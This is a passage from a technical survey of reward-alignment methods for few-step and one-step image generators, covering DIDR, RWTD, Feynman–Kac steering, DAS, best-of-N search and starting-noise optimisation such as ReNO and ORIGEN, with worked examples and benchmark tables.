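They also trained FLUX.2 4B on a mix of rewards that included GenEval. Its GenEval score rose from 0.77 to 0.90, but its score on GenEval2, which they did not use as a reward, rose only from 0.24 to 0.28, so much of the improvement seems specific to GenEval's type of prompt. Accuracy at writing text, also not used as a reward, rose from 0.64 to 0.69.

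### Terminal reward domination

Diff-Instruct++ and Diff-Instruct* already train one-step generators with a reward gradient and a distillation loss. Their objective is to maximise

E[r(x₀)] − λ·∫ w(t)·D(p_θ,ₜ ‖ p_base,ₜ) dt

where D measures the difference between the student's and the teacher's images after both have received noise of level t, and w(t) weights the noise levels. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward*, argue that the two terms don't match. The reward applies to clean images, but most of the penalty applies to noisy ones, where different kinds of image look alike. A student can therefore drop a whole kind of image at little cost. They call this terminal reward domination.

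Wu and colleagues use the example of a distribution with two equal, narrow peaks at −2 and 2 and a reward of 1 for positive numbers. At λ = 1, the reward-tilted distribution puts 73% of its probability on positive numbers. They calculate that optimizing the objective above puts all the probability on the positive peak whenever λ is below about 1.35. In a small experiment at λ = 1, nearly all Diff-Instruct++ outputs were positive.

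Much of this collapse happens because the penalty is small overall. In their calculation, the penalty for dropping the negative peak is less than 0.1, compared with log 2 (0.69) under the ordinary KL penalty on clean outputs. Setting λ slightly above 1.35 would be enough to prevent complete collapse. But in general, no λ makes this objective's optimum equal to the tilted distribution. The method of Huang and colleagues has the same weakness in practice, because its distillation loss also compares noisy states.

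The proposed remedy, Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward (DIDR), tilts the clean distribution first and then adds noise to the result. The student's target score at each noise level becomes the teacher's score plus a correction:

∇ log E[exp(r(x₀)/λ) | xₜ]

To estimate the correction, the program takes a noisy student image, has the teacher denoise it in four different ways with four steps each, and averages the reward gradients, giving more weight to images with higher rewards. Each update therefore needs sixteen teacher steps that gradients can pass through. At high noise levels, the image contains little information about the final one, so the correction becomes weak.

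Wu and colleagues trained a one-step version of SDXL on PickScore, starting from a DMD2 model.

| Model | Steps | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 50 | 22.8 | 0.82 | 0.551 | 15.9 |
| DMD2 | 1 | 22.3 | 0.83 | 0.557 | 13.7 |
| Diff-Instruct, no added reward | 1 | 22.4 | 0.92 | 0.560 | 19.3 |
| Diff-Instruct++ | 1 | 22.4 | 0.92 | 0.560 | 19.0 |
| Diff-Instruct* | 1 | 23.1 | 1.01 | 0.555 | 18.9 |
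| DIDR | 1 | 23.5 | 1.04 | 0.579 | 18.8 |
| DIDR, longer training | 1 | 23.9 | 1.10 | 0.566 | 20.6 |

DIDR gets more reward at the same FID, so it is the better method here. But the table shows little sign of reward domination in the older methods. Diff-Instruct++ scores almost the same as Diff-Instruct without a reward, so its reward term seems too weak rather than too strong. Neither older method has a worse FID than plain Diff-Instruct. The two-peak example shows that reward domination can happen, but not that it limited these image models.

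### Aligning a one-step generator by transport

Reward-Weighted Transport Distillation (RWTD), from *Aligning One-Step Generative Models with Reward-Weighted Transport Distillation* (Wang, Cheng and Ying, 2026), needs images, their rewards and a pretrained network, such as DINOv2, that turns images into feature vectors. It uses neither a teacher nor a reward gradient.

For each prompt, the program generates 24 images with the current generator and 24 with the frozen original. It weights the images in each set in proportion to exp(r/λ). The current set then supplies 85% of the target and the original set 15%.

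Next, the program uses optimal transport to decide which target images each current image should move towards. Optimal transport finds the assignment that uses up all the target weights with the smallest total squared distance in feature space. Suppose three current images have the single-number features 0, 1 and 10, and the target puts two thirds of its weight at 1 and one third at 10. Optimal transport moves the image at 0 to 1 and leaves the other two in place. If each image instead drew its destination at random from the target, its average destination would be 4, which is far from both targets.

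The new features are a fifth of the way from the old ones to the assigned destination (0.2 for the first image in the example). The generator then learns by least squares to produce an image with those features from the same starting noise. Gradients pass through the feature network and the generator, but not the reward.

Because the target includes the generator's own best images, it moves as training progresses. If the updates were exact, they would settle at a distribution proportional to

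p_base(x)·exp(r(x)/λ) / (1 − c·exp(r(x)/λ))

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one for the chosen mix. With only original images in the target, c is zero and the result is the ordinary tilted distribution. In the earlier example with three outcomes, the tilt at λ = 1 gave probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. With 15% original images, they become 0.03, 0.07 and 0.90. The mix is thus much more aggressive than its λ suggests, although every outcome keeps at least 15% of its tilted probability.

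Wang and colleagues trained two one-step generators on GenEval-style prompts. Since GenEval's yes-or-no score gives little guidance on hard prompts, they also used the detector's confidence to reward partial success and added a bonus for a fully correct image. They used the same reward for the rival methods.

| Generator | Before | DrPO | RWTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
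| SANA-Sprint, 1.6 billion parameters | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

DrPO also compares images in feature space, but moves them according to the ranking of their rewards. RWTD improved SANA-Sprint's score for object position most, from 0.54 to 0.73, while its counting score only rose from 0.59 to 0.61. Training with RWTD took 197 GPU-hours, about the same as with DrPO. A version of RWTD whose target contained only original images plateaued near 0.77, so part of the gain comes from learning from the generator's own successful images.

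In another experiment, the same generator was trained with HPSv2, a differentiable preference model, as the reward. FAV uses the reward's gradient and is also designed to keep the images varied.

| Method | HPSv2 (trained on) | PickScore | CLIP score | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.31 | 22.75 | 0.275 | 1.15 | 0.73 |
| RWTD | 32.45 | 23.04 | 0.276 | 1.36 | 0.75 |
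| DrPO | 32.04 | 22.90 | 0.271 | 1.29 | 0.72 |
| FAV | 35.74 | 22.93 | 0.272 | 1.32 | 0.72 |
| DRaFT | 37.02 | 22.76 | 0.257 | 1.31 | 0.62 |

RWTD was the only method to improve every score. DRaFT severely damaged the generator's ability to follow prompts, much as direct fine-tuning made Shin and colleagues' text generator repetitive. But DRaFT raised its reward about three times as much as RWTD did. Stopping DRaFT at an HPSv2 of 32.45 would have tested more fairly whether transport does less harm for the same gain. FAV further weakens the case against gradients, since it raised HPSv2 by more than five points and lost only 0.01 on GenEval.

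When Wang and colleagues left the original images out of the target, variety fell sharply and even HPSv2, the reward used in training, dropped to 28.50, below its starting value. Replacing optimal transport with random assignment did less damage, lowering PickScore from 23.02 to 22.70.

### Adapting the many-step methods

Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT need the velocity at an instant, but MeanFlow and similar generators predict an average velocity. The two differ on a curved path, just as the slope of a curve at a point differs from the slope of a line between two of its points. Lin and colleagues tested unmodified versions of Flow-GRPO, Advantage Weighted Matching and DiffusionNFT, which ignore this difference, on generators of at most four steps distilled from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. All three reached lower GenEval2 scores than the versions Lin and colleagues had adapted.

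The fix is to recover the instantaneous velocity. A MeanFlow network takes the start and end of the interval as inputs, so setting them equal gives the velocity at that instant. A DMD student doesn't take an interval as input, so a second network has to learn the velocity from images the student generates.

Lin and colleagues compared seven adapted methods in shared code, on this image generator and on a video generator. Reward gradients helped, as mentioned above, and even simple backpropagation of the reward was a strong baseline. For black-box rewards, the DiffusionNFT versions generally reached high scores in relatively few updates, though each update could take longer. Versions with the second network were faster per update on images but slower on video, and they often lowered scores outside training more. Running the fine-tuned generators for extra steps did not consistently improve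 results, so more steps at inference cannot reliably replace better training.

### What each method requires

| Method | Other networks in training | Reward gradient | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDM-R1 | Teacher, surrogate reward, model of the student's score | No | 4 in tests |
| Reward-tilted distribution matching | Teacher, model of the student's score | For the last step only | At least 2 for a black-box reward |
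| Diff-Instruct++, Diff-Instruct* and DIDR | Teacher, model of the student's score | Yes | 1 |
| RWTD | Frozen original generator, feature network | No | 1 |
| Adapted DiffusionNFT | Sometimes a second velocity network | No | Few |

TDM-R1's losses would also work with a single step, but that would leave no intermediate states to score, and Luo and colleagues tested only four steps. RWTD requires the least and has raised a black-box reward in one-step generation, but its best GenEval score is 0.80, compared with 0.92 and 0.94 for the two four-step methods. The methods also differed in base model, form of reward and length of training, so we can't attribute the gap to the number of steps alone.

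## Feynman–Kac steering and search along the sampling path at inference

Best-of-N finishes every candidate before scoring any of them, so it uses much of its computation on images that had already gone wrong halfway through sampling. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) introduces Feynman–Kac (FK) steering, which scores candidates during sampling and replaces the weak ones with copies of the strong ones. The method does not change the model's weights, and it works with black-box rewards. Like Flow-GRPO, it needs a random sampler, but for a different reason: without fresh noise, all copies of a candidate would turn into the same image.

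### Weights and resampling

FK steering is a form of sequential Monte Carlo, a family of simulation methods that run many random paths side by side and select among them on the way. Each path is a particle. At a few chosen times, the program does three things:

1. It estimates the reward r̂(xₜ) that each particle is heading for.
2. It turns the estimates into weights.
3. It draws a new set of k particles from the old set, with probabilities proportional to the weights. The same particle can come up several times or not at all.

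Sampling then continues with new noise until the next check. The simplest weight depends on how much a particle's estimate has changed since the last check:

G = exp((r̂_now − r̂_before)/λ)

The product of these weights along a whole path is exp(r(x₀)/λ) times a constant, because the intermediate estimates cancel. With unlimited particles, the finished images therefore follow the reward-tilted distribution. Any other weights with the same product give the same distribution in this limit, but with few particles the choice of weights affects the result.

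Suppose λ = 1 and there are four particles, all with an estimate of 0 at the start. At the first check they look like this:

| Particle | Estimated reward | Weight | Probability per draw | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.46 | 1.82 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.28 | 1.10 |
| C | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| D | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.41 |

Four draws might give A, A, B and C, which ends D's path. With so few particles, the result depends heavily on luck. A has a 9% chance of never being drawn, and D has a 35% chance of being drawn at least once.

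By the second check, new noise has separated the two copies of A. Suppose their estimates are 1.6 and 0.7, while B has reached 0.9 and C 0.6. The weights are then 1.82, 0.74, 1.49 and 1.82. C has the lowest estimate but ties for the largest weight, because it has improved by 0.6 and its low starting estimate was already counted at the first check.

For images, Singhal and colleagues preferred a weight that uses the highest estimate on the path so far. In the example, this gives weights of 4.95, 2.72, 2.46 and 1.82, so the leading particles gain an advantage at every check. The weight at the last check divides out the earlier ones so that the product of all the weights is correct. This version scored higher on GenEval than the simple one, but its particles were less varied.

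The image experiments used 100 sampling steps, with a check after every 20, and a λ of 0.1. At that λ, each draw at the first check would pick particle A with probability 0.993, so all four particles would become copies of A 97% of the time. ImageReward, the reward in these experiments, runs from about −2 to 2, so gaps of half a point are probably common. FK steering at this setting therefore tends to settle on one candidate early and then search among variations of it.

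### Copies need fresh noise

With an ODE sampler, the two copies of A would be in the same state and follow the same path to the same image. Resampling would produce only images that the four original starts would have produced without it. Best-of-4 from those starts would do at least as well on the same reward, so resampling could only save time, by ending weak paths early.

Singhal and colleagues avoid this with a sampler that adds noise at every step. For flow models, *Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ODE-to-SDE conversion as Flow-GRPO, but sets the noise constant a to 0.3 instead of 0.7 to protect image quality.

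At that level, copies stay close together. For a flow model whose data follow N(0, 1), the outputs of two copies made at t = 0.9 have a correlation of 0.82 when a = 0.3 and 0.34 when a = 0.7. With a = 0.3, copies made at t = 0.5 have a correlation of 0.97, so copying that late adds almost no variety.

### Scoring an unfinished image

The reward function expects a finished image, but a particle at a check is still partly noise. Its ideal score is the value of the state:

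V(xₜ) = log E[exp(r(x₀)/λ) | xₜ]

where the average covers all the images that the state could still become. Computing this would require many complete sampling runs. FK steering usually takes a shortcut and applies the reward to a single estimate, the average of those images, which follows directly from the velocity:

x̂₀ = E[x₀ | xₜ] = xₜ − t·v(xₜ, t)

Diffusion researchers write the same estimate in terms of the score and call it Tweedie's formula. The estimate needs no extra run of the generator, which already computes v at every step.

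The reward of an average can differ greatly from the average reward. Suppose the reward is x², and one state leads to −1 or 1 with equal probability. Both outcomes have a reward of 1, but the estimate x̂₀ is their average, 0, which has a reward of 0. Another state always leads to 0.5, with a reward of 0.25. FK steering would favour the second state, although the first always leads to a higher reward. With images, the average of a car on the left and a car on the right is a picture of two faint cars, which a reward model may score badly or count as two cars.

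These errors shrink as the noise disappears, and the final weights correct for them if there are enough particles. With four particles, the program usually can't recover a good one that it drops at the first check.

Singhal and colleagues describe two better ways to score a state. One is to generate several complete samples from it and average exp(r/λ) over them, which multiplies the sampling computation. The other is to train a network to predict the value from a noisy image, which requires a new network for every reward.

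### Meta Flow Maps

A fast generator that could produce many possible outcomes from one state would remove most of that cost. An ordinary flow map can't do this, because it has a single output for each xₜ. Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment*, give the network a second noise input:

x₀ = M(ε; xₜ, t)

Each new draw of ε gives another image that fits xₜ, for one run of the network. With N draws, the value is approximately

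V(xₜ) ≈ log[(1/N)·Σᵢ exp(r(M(εᵢ; xₜ, t))/λ)]

At λ = 1, the two states in the example above now get values of 1 and 0.25, which is the right order.

To train such a network, the program adds noise to the same real image twice, independently:

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·z and yₛ = (1 − s)·x₀ + s·z′

The network takes both noisy versions as input and learns to predict z′ − x₀, the velocity of the second one. Because xₜ is an input, the prediction averages only over images that fit xₜ. Following this velocity from pure noise at s = 1 to s = 0 produces a random image consistent with xₜ. A consistency loss, like those for other flow maps, then trains the network to do this in one step.

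A pretrained flow model can supply the training velocities, because two noisy versions of an image contain the same information as a single less noisy one. At t = s = 0.5, for example, dividing each version by 0.5 gives the image plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the two reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.71, which is equivalent to one noisy image at t = 0.41, where the pretrained model can make its usual prediction.

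Potaptchik and colleagues mainly use the value's gradient to push a single particle, with no copying or dropping:

xₜ₋ₕ = xₜ − h·[v(xₜ, t) − (t/(1 − t))·∇V(xₜ)]

This is an ODE step, so it adds no fresh noise. In the one-dimensional case used for Adjoint Matching, where the base outputs follow N(0, 1), r(x) = x and λ = 1, the steered samples have a mean of 1 − t at every time t, so they end at t = 0 with the full shift of 1 that the tilted distribution requires. Under Adjoint Matching's path penalty, a deterministic sampler gained no shift. The path can be deterministic here because the program computes the push directly from the possible outcomes, and the randomness is in the draws of ε.

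The main experiments used an ImageNet image generator distilled from a deterministic flow map. The second noise input reduced image quality somewhat, raising FID from the original model's 2.16 to 3.72 in one step and from 1.51 to 1.97 in four steps. Potaptchik and colleagues then steered images of tabby cats towards ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 in separate runs. Even with N = 1, steering beat best-of-1000 on all three rewards with over 100 times fewer network evaluations. Steering with PickScore also beat best-of-1000 on HPSv2, and vice versa, so the gain was not specific to one reward model.

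That comparison covers one class of image and one prompt, and all the rewards had gradients. The count of network evaluations leaves out the time spent computing those gradients. With N = 1, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, so the push raises the reward of one random outcome and doesn't steer samples toward the tilted distribution. In a test on handwritten digits, the generated mix of digits came closer to the target mix as N grew. Potaptchik and colleagues proved that the error shrinks with more outcomes and more steps, but the constant in their bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Their gradient-free estimate of the push did consistently worse on ImageNet than a heuristic search with the same network.

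### Better starting particles

Particles normally start from Gaussian noise. Sampling from the tilted distribution requires starts that lead to high reward to be used more often than they occur in that noise, unless the final sample is independent of the start, as it is with Adjoint Matching's sampler. Resampling can only choose among the starts already drawn. If one start in a hundred is good, four random particles will include a good one only about 4% of the time.

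*Ψ-Sampler* (Yoon, Min and colleagues, 2025) therefore searches for good starting noise before sampling begins. It uses a Markov chain that repeatedly makes a random change to the noise and accepts or rejects it, so that the chain visits each start about in proportion to its probability under the tilted distribution. The basic change mixes in some fresh noise, as Neighbor GRPO does to make its neighbours, and Ψ-Sampler adds a push along the reward's gradient. Yoon and colleagues report improvements in placing objects according to a layout, generating the right number of objects, and aesthetic quality.

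A chain can get stuck around one good start. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (2026) applies a standard remedy, parallel tempering, which runs several chains with different values of λ. Chains with a larger λ give reward less weight and explore more widely, and two chains can occasionally swap states. For example, chains with λ = 0.5 and λ = 2 always swap if the λ = 2 chain has the higher reward. If its reward is lower by 1, they swap with probability exp(−1.5), or 22%.

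Scoring the starting points is harder than moving between them. At t = 1, an exact Tweedie estimate would be the same average image for every starting point z, so a useful score must come from a prediction that depends on z.

### Feynman–Kac steering against fine-tuned models

*Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) points out that even a new version of the same model needs its own fine-tuning run. FK steering works on the new version immediately. Singhal and colleagues compared fine-tuning with FK steering on several versions of Stable Diffusion. One of the fine-tuned models was trained with DDPO and the others with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of images ranked by people. FK steering and best-of-4 both used ImageReward to select samples. The table gives GenEval scores, which neither method optimised.

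| Base model | One image | Fine-tuned, one image | Best of 4 | FK steering, 4 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.441 | 0.437 (DDPO) | 0.546 | 0.549 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.448 | 0.467 (DPO) | 0.524 | 0.546 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.510 | – | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| SDXL | 0.557 | 0.581 (DPO) | 0.635 | 0.649 |

FK steering beat the fine-tuned models, but so did best-of-4, which alone achieved 77% to 97% of FK steering's improvement over a single image. The fine-tuned models were also weak baselines, since the DDPO model scored no better than its base and neither method had trained on GenEval. Flow-GRPO, which did train on GenEval, later raised a stronger base model's score from 0.63 to 0.95, well above any score in this table. The results support search over fine-tuning for a general preference, but not for a specific skill that a developer can train directly.

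The two approaches also work together. Steering the fine-tuned SDXL model raised its GenEval score from 0.58 to 0.65 or 0.68 (the paper gives both figures).

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, FK steering took less time than guidance by the reward's gradient and reached a higher mean ImageReward. A single image took 2.4 seconds and had a mean ImageReward of 0.19. FK steering with four particles took 8.1 seconds and reached 0.90, while gradient guidance on one path took 20 seconds and reached 0.67. Combining the two methods took 55 seconds and reached 1.29.

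Steering had a clearer advantage over best-of-N with text diffusion models. With a small language model's perplexity as the reward, steering with four particles lowered the perplexity of one model's text from 23.2 to 11.0. Best-of-4 reached 13.6 and best-of-8 reached 11.2, so steering roughly matched best-of-N with twice as many candidates. As with other fluency rewards, the variety of words fell.

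The largest effect came in a safety test for toxic text, using another generator that produced it only 0.3% of the time without steering. FK steering with eight particles raised the rate to 64.7%. Best-of-8 would reach only about 2.4%, even with perfect selection, because at least one of the eight samples would have to be toxic by chance. Selection along the path can build up a rare property in stages, which matters much less when one candidate in two or three is already good.

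### DAS and over-optimisation

DAS (Diffusion Alignment as Sampling), from Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization*, also resamples particles, but makes two changes. It pushes each particle along the gradient of its estimated reward, and it phases the reward in gradually, a technique called tempering. At time t, the particles aim for the distribution

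πₜ(xₜ) ∝ pₜ(xₜ)·exp(τₜ·r̂(xₜ)/λ)

where pₜ is the base model's distribution at that time and τₜ rises from 0 to 1. The reward therefore has little influence early on, when the Tweedie estimate is poor. The push makes some steps more likely than they were under the base model, so the weight has to correct for it:

w = [p_base(xₜ₋ₕ | xₜ) / m(xₜ₋ₕ | xₜ)]·exp((τₜ₋ₕ·r̂(xₜ₋ₕ) − τₜ·r̂(xₜ))/λ)

Here m is the probability density of the pushed step. If the push moves a particle somewhere the base model would rarely go, the first factor is small and the particle is less likely to survive. Like Flow-GRPO's ratio, this factor exists only because each step is random.

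Tempering mattered more than the number of particles. When Kim and colleagues optimised the aesthetic score without tempering, ImageReward was low even with 32 particles, a sign of over-optimisation. With tempering, four or eight particles were enough to do well on both measures.

Kim and colleagues compared DAS on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDPO and with AlignProp, which backpropagates the reward through the sampler much as DRaFT does. They optimised the aesthetic score and PickScore in separate experiments. DAS matched or exceeded the fine-tuned models on the target reward, scored higher on two other preference models, and produced more varied images. Adding a KL penalty to AlignProp did not close the gap. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the KL divergence in fine-tuning, which penalises the model heavily for generating images outside the tilted distribution but less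 for missing some of that distribution's peaks.

In a second test, the aesthetic score was a black box that could be evaluated only 1,024 times. Each method trained a differentiable surrogate of the reward on those evaluations. SEIKO fine-tuned the generator by backpropagating through the surrogate with a KL penalty, while DAS used the surrogate to guide its search. UCB and Bootstrap are two ways to account for the surrogate's uncertainty.

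| Method | Aesthetic score (target) | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Diversity (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEIKO, UCB | 6.88 | 0.25 | −0.31 | 0.51 |
| SEIKO, Bootstrap | 6.51 | 0.25 | −1.01 | 0.49 |
| DAS, UCB | 6.77 | 0.28 | 1.25 | 0.66 |
| DAS, Bootstrap | 6.73 | 0.28 | 1.27 | 0.65 |

This is good evidence that DAS over-optimises less, because the methods reached similar target scores but differed widely on everything else. However, the comparison only covered fine-tuning that backpropagates the reward, which is the approach most prone to collapse. It did not include Adjoint Matching or other methods that limit collapse better. DAS also has to compute reward gradients for several particles every time someone requests an image.

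### Best-of-N at equal running time

Most of these comparisons measure compute by counting particles or network evaluations. Rawal and colleagues instead gave each method the same amount of time, up to 300 seconds per prompt, including the time to score candidates. They did not test FK steering, but they did test breadth-first search, which is similar because it also resamples particles at intermediate steps. They also tested depth-first search, which returns to a noisier state when a candidate scores poorly, and zeroth-order search, which looks for better starting noise. A vision-language model with seven billion parameters chose among the candidates. The table shows GenEval scores averaged over the whole time budget.

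| Method | Wan2.1, 1.3 billion parameters | Wan2.1, 14 billion | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroth-order search | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Depth-first search | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Breadth-first search | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Best-of-N | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Flash-BoN | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

Best-of-N beat all three guided searches on every model, and also on two other benchmarks. When Rawal and colleagues counted only network evaluations, breadth-first search did slightly better than best-of-N on the smallest model at large budgets, but this advantage disappeared when they also counted the time spent on its frequent scoring.

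The result depends partly on the setup. A large vision-language model can take longer to score an image than the generator takes for a denoising step, so every intermediate check adds substantial time. ImageReward is much smaller, and Singhal and colleagues' run with four particles took less than four times as long as generating one image. The low noise level on FLUX.1-dev would also have kept copies similar, which limits what resampling can find. In addition, the models often produce what these prompts describe, whereas the toxic text was a rare output. Best-of-N is the stronger default for ordinary prompts with a slow scoring model, while guided search is more promising when scoring is fast or the desired output is rare.

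Flash-BoN improves best-of-N by generating the candidates faster, as rough drafts. To make a draft, it skips some of the network's layers, predicts the outputs of others from earlier steps, and stops slightly early. The picker then selects one draft, and the full model completes it. An automatic search finds the best combination of shortcuts once for each model. Drafts helped most on the larger models, which take longest to generate a full image. Given 300 seconds, the smallest model with Flash-BoN did about as well on one benchmark as the 14-billion-parameter model did in 120 to 150 seconds.

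With that many candidates, choosing becomes the harder part. The picker scored drafts from 1 to 10, but for over 80% of prompts, several drafts tied for the highest score. Rawal and colleagues therefore keep the better half and have the picker compare those drafts in pairs, then rate them from the results as chess players are rated. This selected better drafts than the scores alone.

Search also over-optimised the scorer used to pick images. When ImageReward was used both to pick the images and to evaluate them, the score rose from 0.33 to about 1.22 with the first batch of candidates and then stayed flat, and the chosen images converged on a narrow style. When other scorers were used to pick the images, the ImageReward score rose only to about 0.6. Picking with general vision-language models gave smaller but more consistent gains across all the measures.

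Rawal and colleagues also used drafts to speed up Flow-GRPO. They generated 16 drafts per prompt and trained on the best six and the worst two. After 60 updates, the model matched the final score of ordinary Flow-GRPO, which took about ten times as many. The two methods' final scores were close, at 0.699 and 0.692, so the drafts mainly saved training time.

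## ZeNO and the search for a better starting noise

A one-step generator has no intermediate states, so Feynman–Kac steering has nothing to resample and reduces to best-of-N. The starting noise is the only thing left to choose. ZeNO (Zeroth-order Noise Optimization) keeps the generator frozen and improves the noise for each output over a few hundred rounds, using the reward's value but not its gradient. Kim and colleagues, a different group from the developers of DAS, published it in May 2026.

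### Tilting the noise

Suppose a program draws its starting noise from the density

q(z) = N(z; 0, I)·exp(r(G(z))/λ) / Z

instead of the usual Gaussian N(0, I). Here G is a deterministic generator with a fixed prompt, and Z makes the density integrate to one. To find the distribution of the outputs, take any function f of the output and compute its average:

E_q[f(G(z))] = E_{z∼N(0,I)}[f(G(z))·exp(r(G(z))/λ)] / Z = E_{x∼p_base}[f(x)·exp(r(x)/λ)] / Z

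The first equality is the definition of q. The second holds because z enters the average only through G(z), and G(z) follows p_base when z is ordinary Gaussian noise. Setting f = 1 shows that Z is the same constant as in the reward-tilted distribution p_tilt, so the last expression is the average of f under p_tilt. Since this is true for every f, the outputs follow p_tilt exactly.

As a simple check, let G(z) = z, r(x) = x and λ = 1. The density of the noise is then proportional to exp(−z²/2 + z), which equals exp(−(z − 1)²/2) times a constant. This is N(1, 1), the target from the one-dimensional case for Adjoint Matching. Tilting the noise therefore produces the full shift that a deterministic sampler with a fixed starting distribution missed entirely in that case.

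The proof does not need G to be invertible or smooth. The earlier three-outcome example could come from a generator that gives the worst outcome for z below 0, the middle one for z between 0 and 0.84, and the best one for z above 0.84. The tilt at λ = 1 multiplies the density in these ranges by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which after normalization gives the same probabilities as before, 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Within each range, the bell curve keeps its shape because all the noises there give the same output.

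The penalty, the KL divergence of the tilted noise from ordinary noise, also equals the KL divergence of p_tilt from p_base, because the ratio q(z)/N(z; 0, I) depends only on the output. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) starts from the same tilted noise distribution.

Drawing from q is the hard part. A program could draw ordinary noise and accept it with probability exp((r(G(z)) − r_max)/λ), where r_max is the highest possible reward. The accepted noises would follow q exactly. With the three outcomes, the program would accept 38% of the draws, but for a prompt that the model rarely gets right, it would reject almost all of them. Most noise searches therefore look for better noises near good ones, because similar noises usually give similar images.

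### Random and local search

*Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-N (called random search in the paper) with a local method, zero-order search. Zero-order search starts from one noise vector, generates images from a few neighbours at a fixed distance, moves to the neighbour that gave the best image, and repeats.

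The table shows results for FLUX.1-dev on DrawBench prompts. Each search used 2,880 network evaluations, enough to generate 96 images at 30 steps each. The combined picker averages each image's rank under the aesthetic predictor, the CLIP score and ImageReward. The last column shows a grade out of 100 from the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was not used in the search.

| Picker | Search | Aesthetic score | CLIP score | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
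|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic predictor | Random | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| ImageReward | Random | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| ImageReward | Zero-order | 5.79 | 0.73 | 1.50 | 86.2 |
| Combined | Random | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |
| Combined | Zero-order | 5.99 | 0.77 | 1.38 | 87.3 |

Random search did better with both pickers that have two rows in the table. Ma and colleagues explain that local search has to improve a mediocre starting point gradually, while random search can jump anywhere. This freedom was a drawback on ImageNet, where they picked images with a classifier, because random search soon converged on the kind of image the classifier scored highly. Local search kept more variety.

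Ma and colleagues also tried following the reward's true gradient on ImageNet. This had no significant advantage over zero-order search and took more computation, because the gradient had to pass through the whole sampling process.

### Gradient search with ReNO and ORIGEN

With a one-step generator, the gradient passes through only one run of the network. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, used this to make gradient search practical. Each update is

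z ← z + η·∇[K(z) + Σᵢ wᵢ·rᵢ(G(z))], with K(z) = (d − 1)·log‖z‖ − ‖z‖²/2

where d is the number of entries in z, η is the step size, and the rewards rᵢ are ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and the CLIP score, with weights wᵢ. The term K is largest when the length of z is √(d − 1). For the 16,384 entries of SD-Turbo's noise, that length is 128, and nearly all Gaussian vectors of this size have a length within 2 of it.

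K controls only the length, so it doesn't rule out a vector whose entries all equal 1, which also has length 128 but looks nothing like noise. For further protection, Eyring and colleagues stop after 50 updates and clip the gradient. Combining several rewards makes the errors of any one of them harder to exploit. With ImageReward alone, SD-Turbo's aesthetic score fell from 5.65 to 5.61, but with all four rewards it rose to 5.70.

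ReNO raised GenEval, which was not among its rewards, from 0.49 to 0.62 on SD-Turbo and from 0.54 to 0.65 on SDXL-Turbo. FLUX-schnell, a fast relative of FLUX.1-dev, rose from 0.64 to 0.72, passing FLUX.1-dev's 0.68. The gains were uneven. SD-Turbo's counting score rose from 0.38 to 0.60, but its position score rose only from 0.07 to 0.12. Eyring and colleagues suspect that the reward models are a bottleneck because they reason poorly about how the parts of a scene fit together.

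One image took 20 to 50 seconds on an A100 GPU and used 15 to 50 gigabytes of memory, depending on the generator. An earlier method, DOODL, took about 20 minutes per image because it optimised the noise of a 50-step model.

Min, Choi and colleagues (2025) argue in *ORIGEN* that gradient ascent tends to get stuck at the nearest peak, reduces variety and moves the noise away from the Gaussian. But variety does not always fall. In Eyring and colleagues' test with 50 starting noises per prompt, ReNO's images were less alike than those from SD-Turbo alone, with an average similarity of 0.71 compared with 0.77.

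ORIGEN's task is to make objects face a given direction. Its reward uses one network to find each object and another to estimate its orientation. Min and colleagues treat the search as sampling from the tilted noise distribution q, by means of Langevin dynamics:

z ← √(1 − γ)·z + (γ/2λ)·∇r(G(z)) + √γ·ε

Each update shrinks the noise slightly, pushes it towards higher reward and adds fresh noise. With many small steps, the distribution of z approaches q. In the one-dimensional check, the gradient is always 1, so the push adds γ/2 while the shrinking removes about γz/2. The two balance at z = 1, and the fresh noise keeps the variance at 1, so the result is again N(1, 1).

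To converge faster, ORIGEN also adapts its step length to the current reward. Min and colleagues found that it oriented objects more accurately than ReNO. ORIGEN returns the highest-reward image it has visited rather than the last one, so in practice its outputs have a higher reward than true samples from q.

### Estimating a direction from reward values

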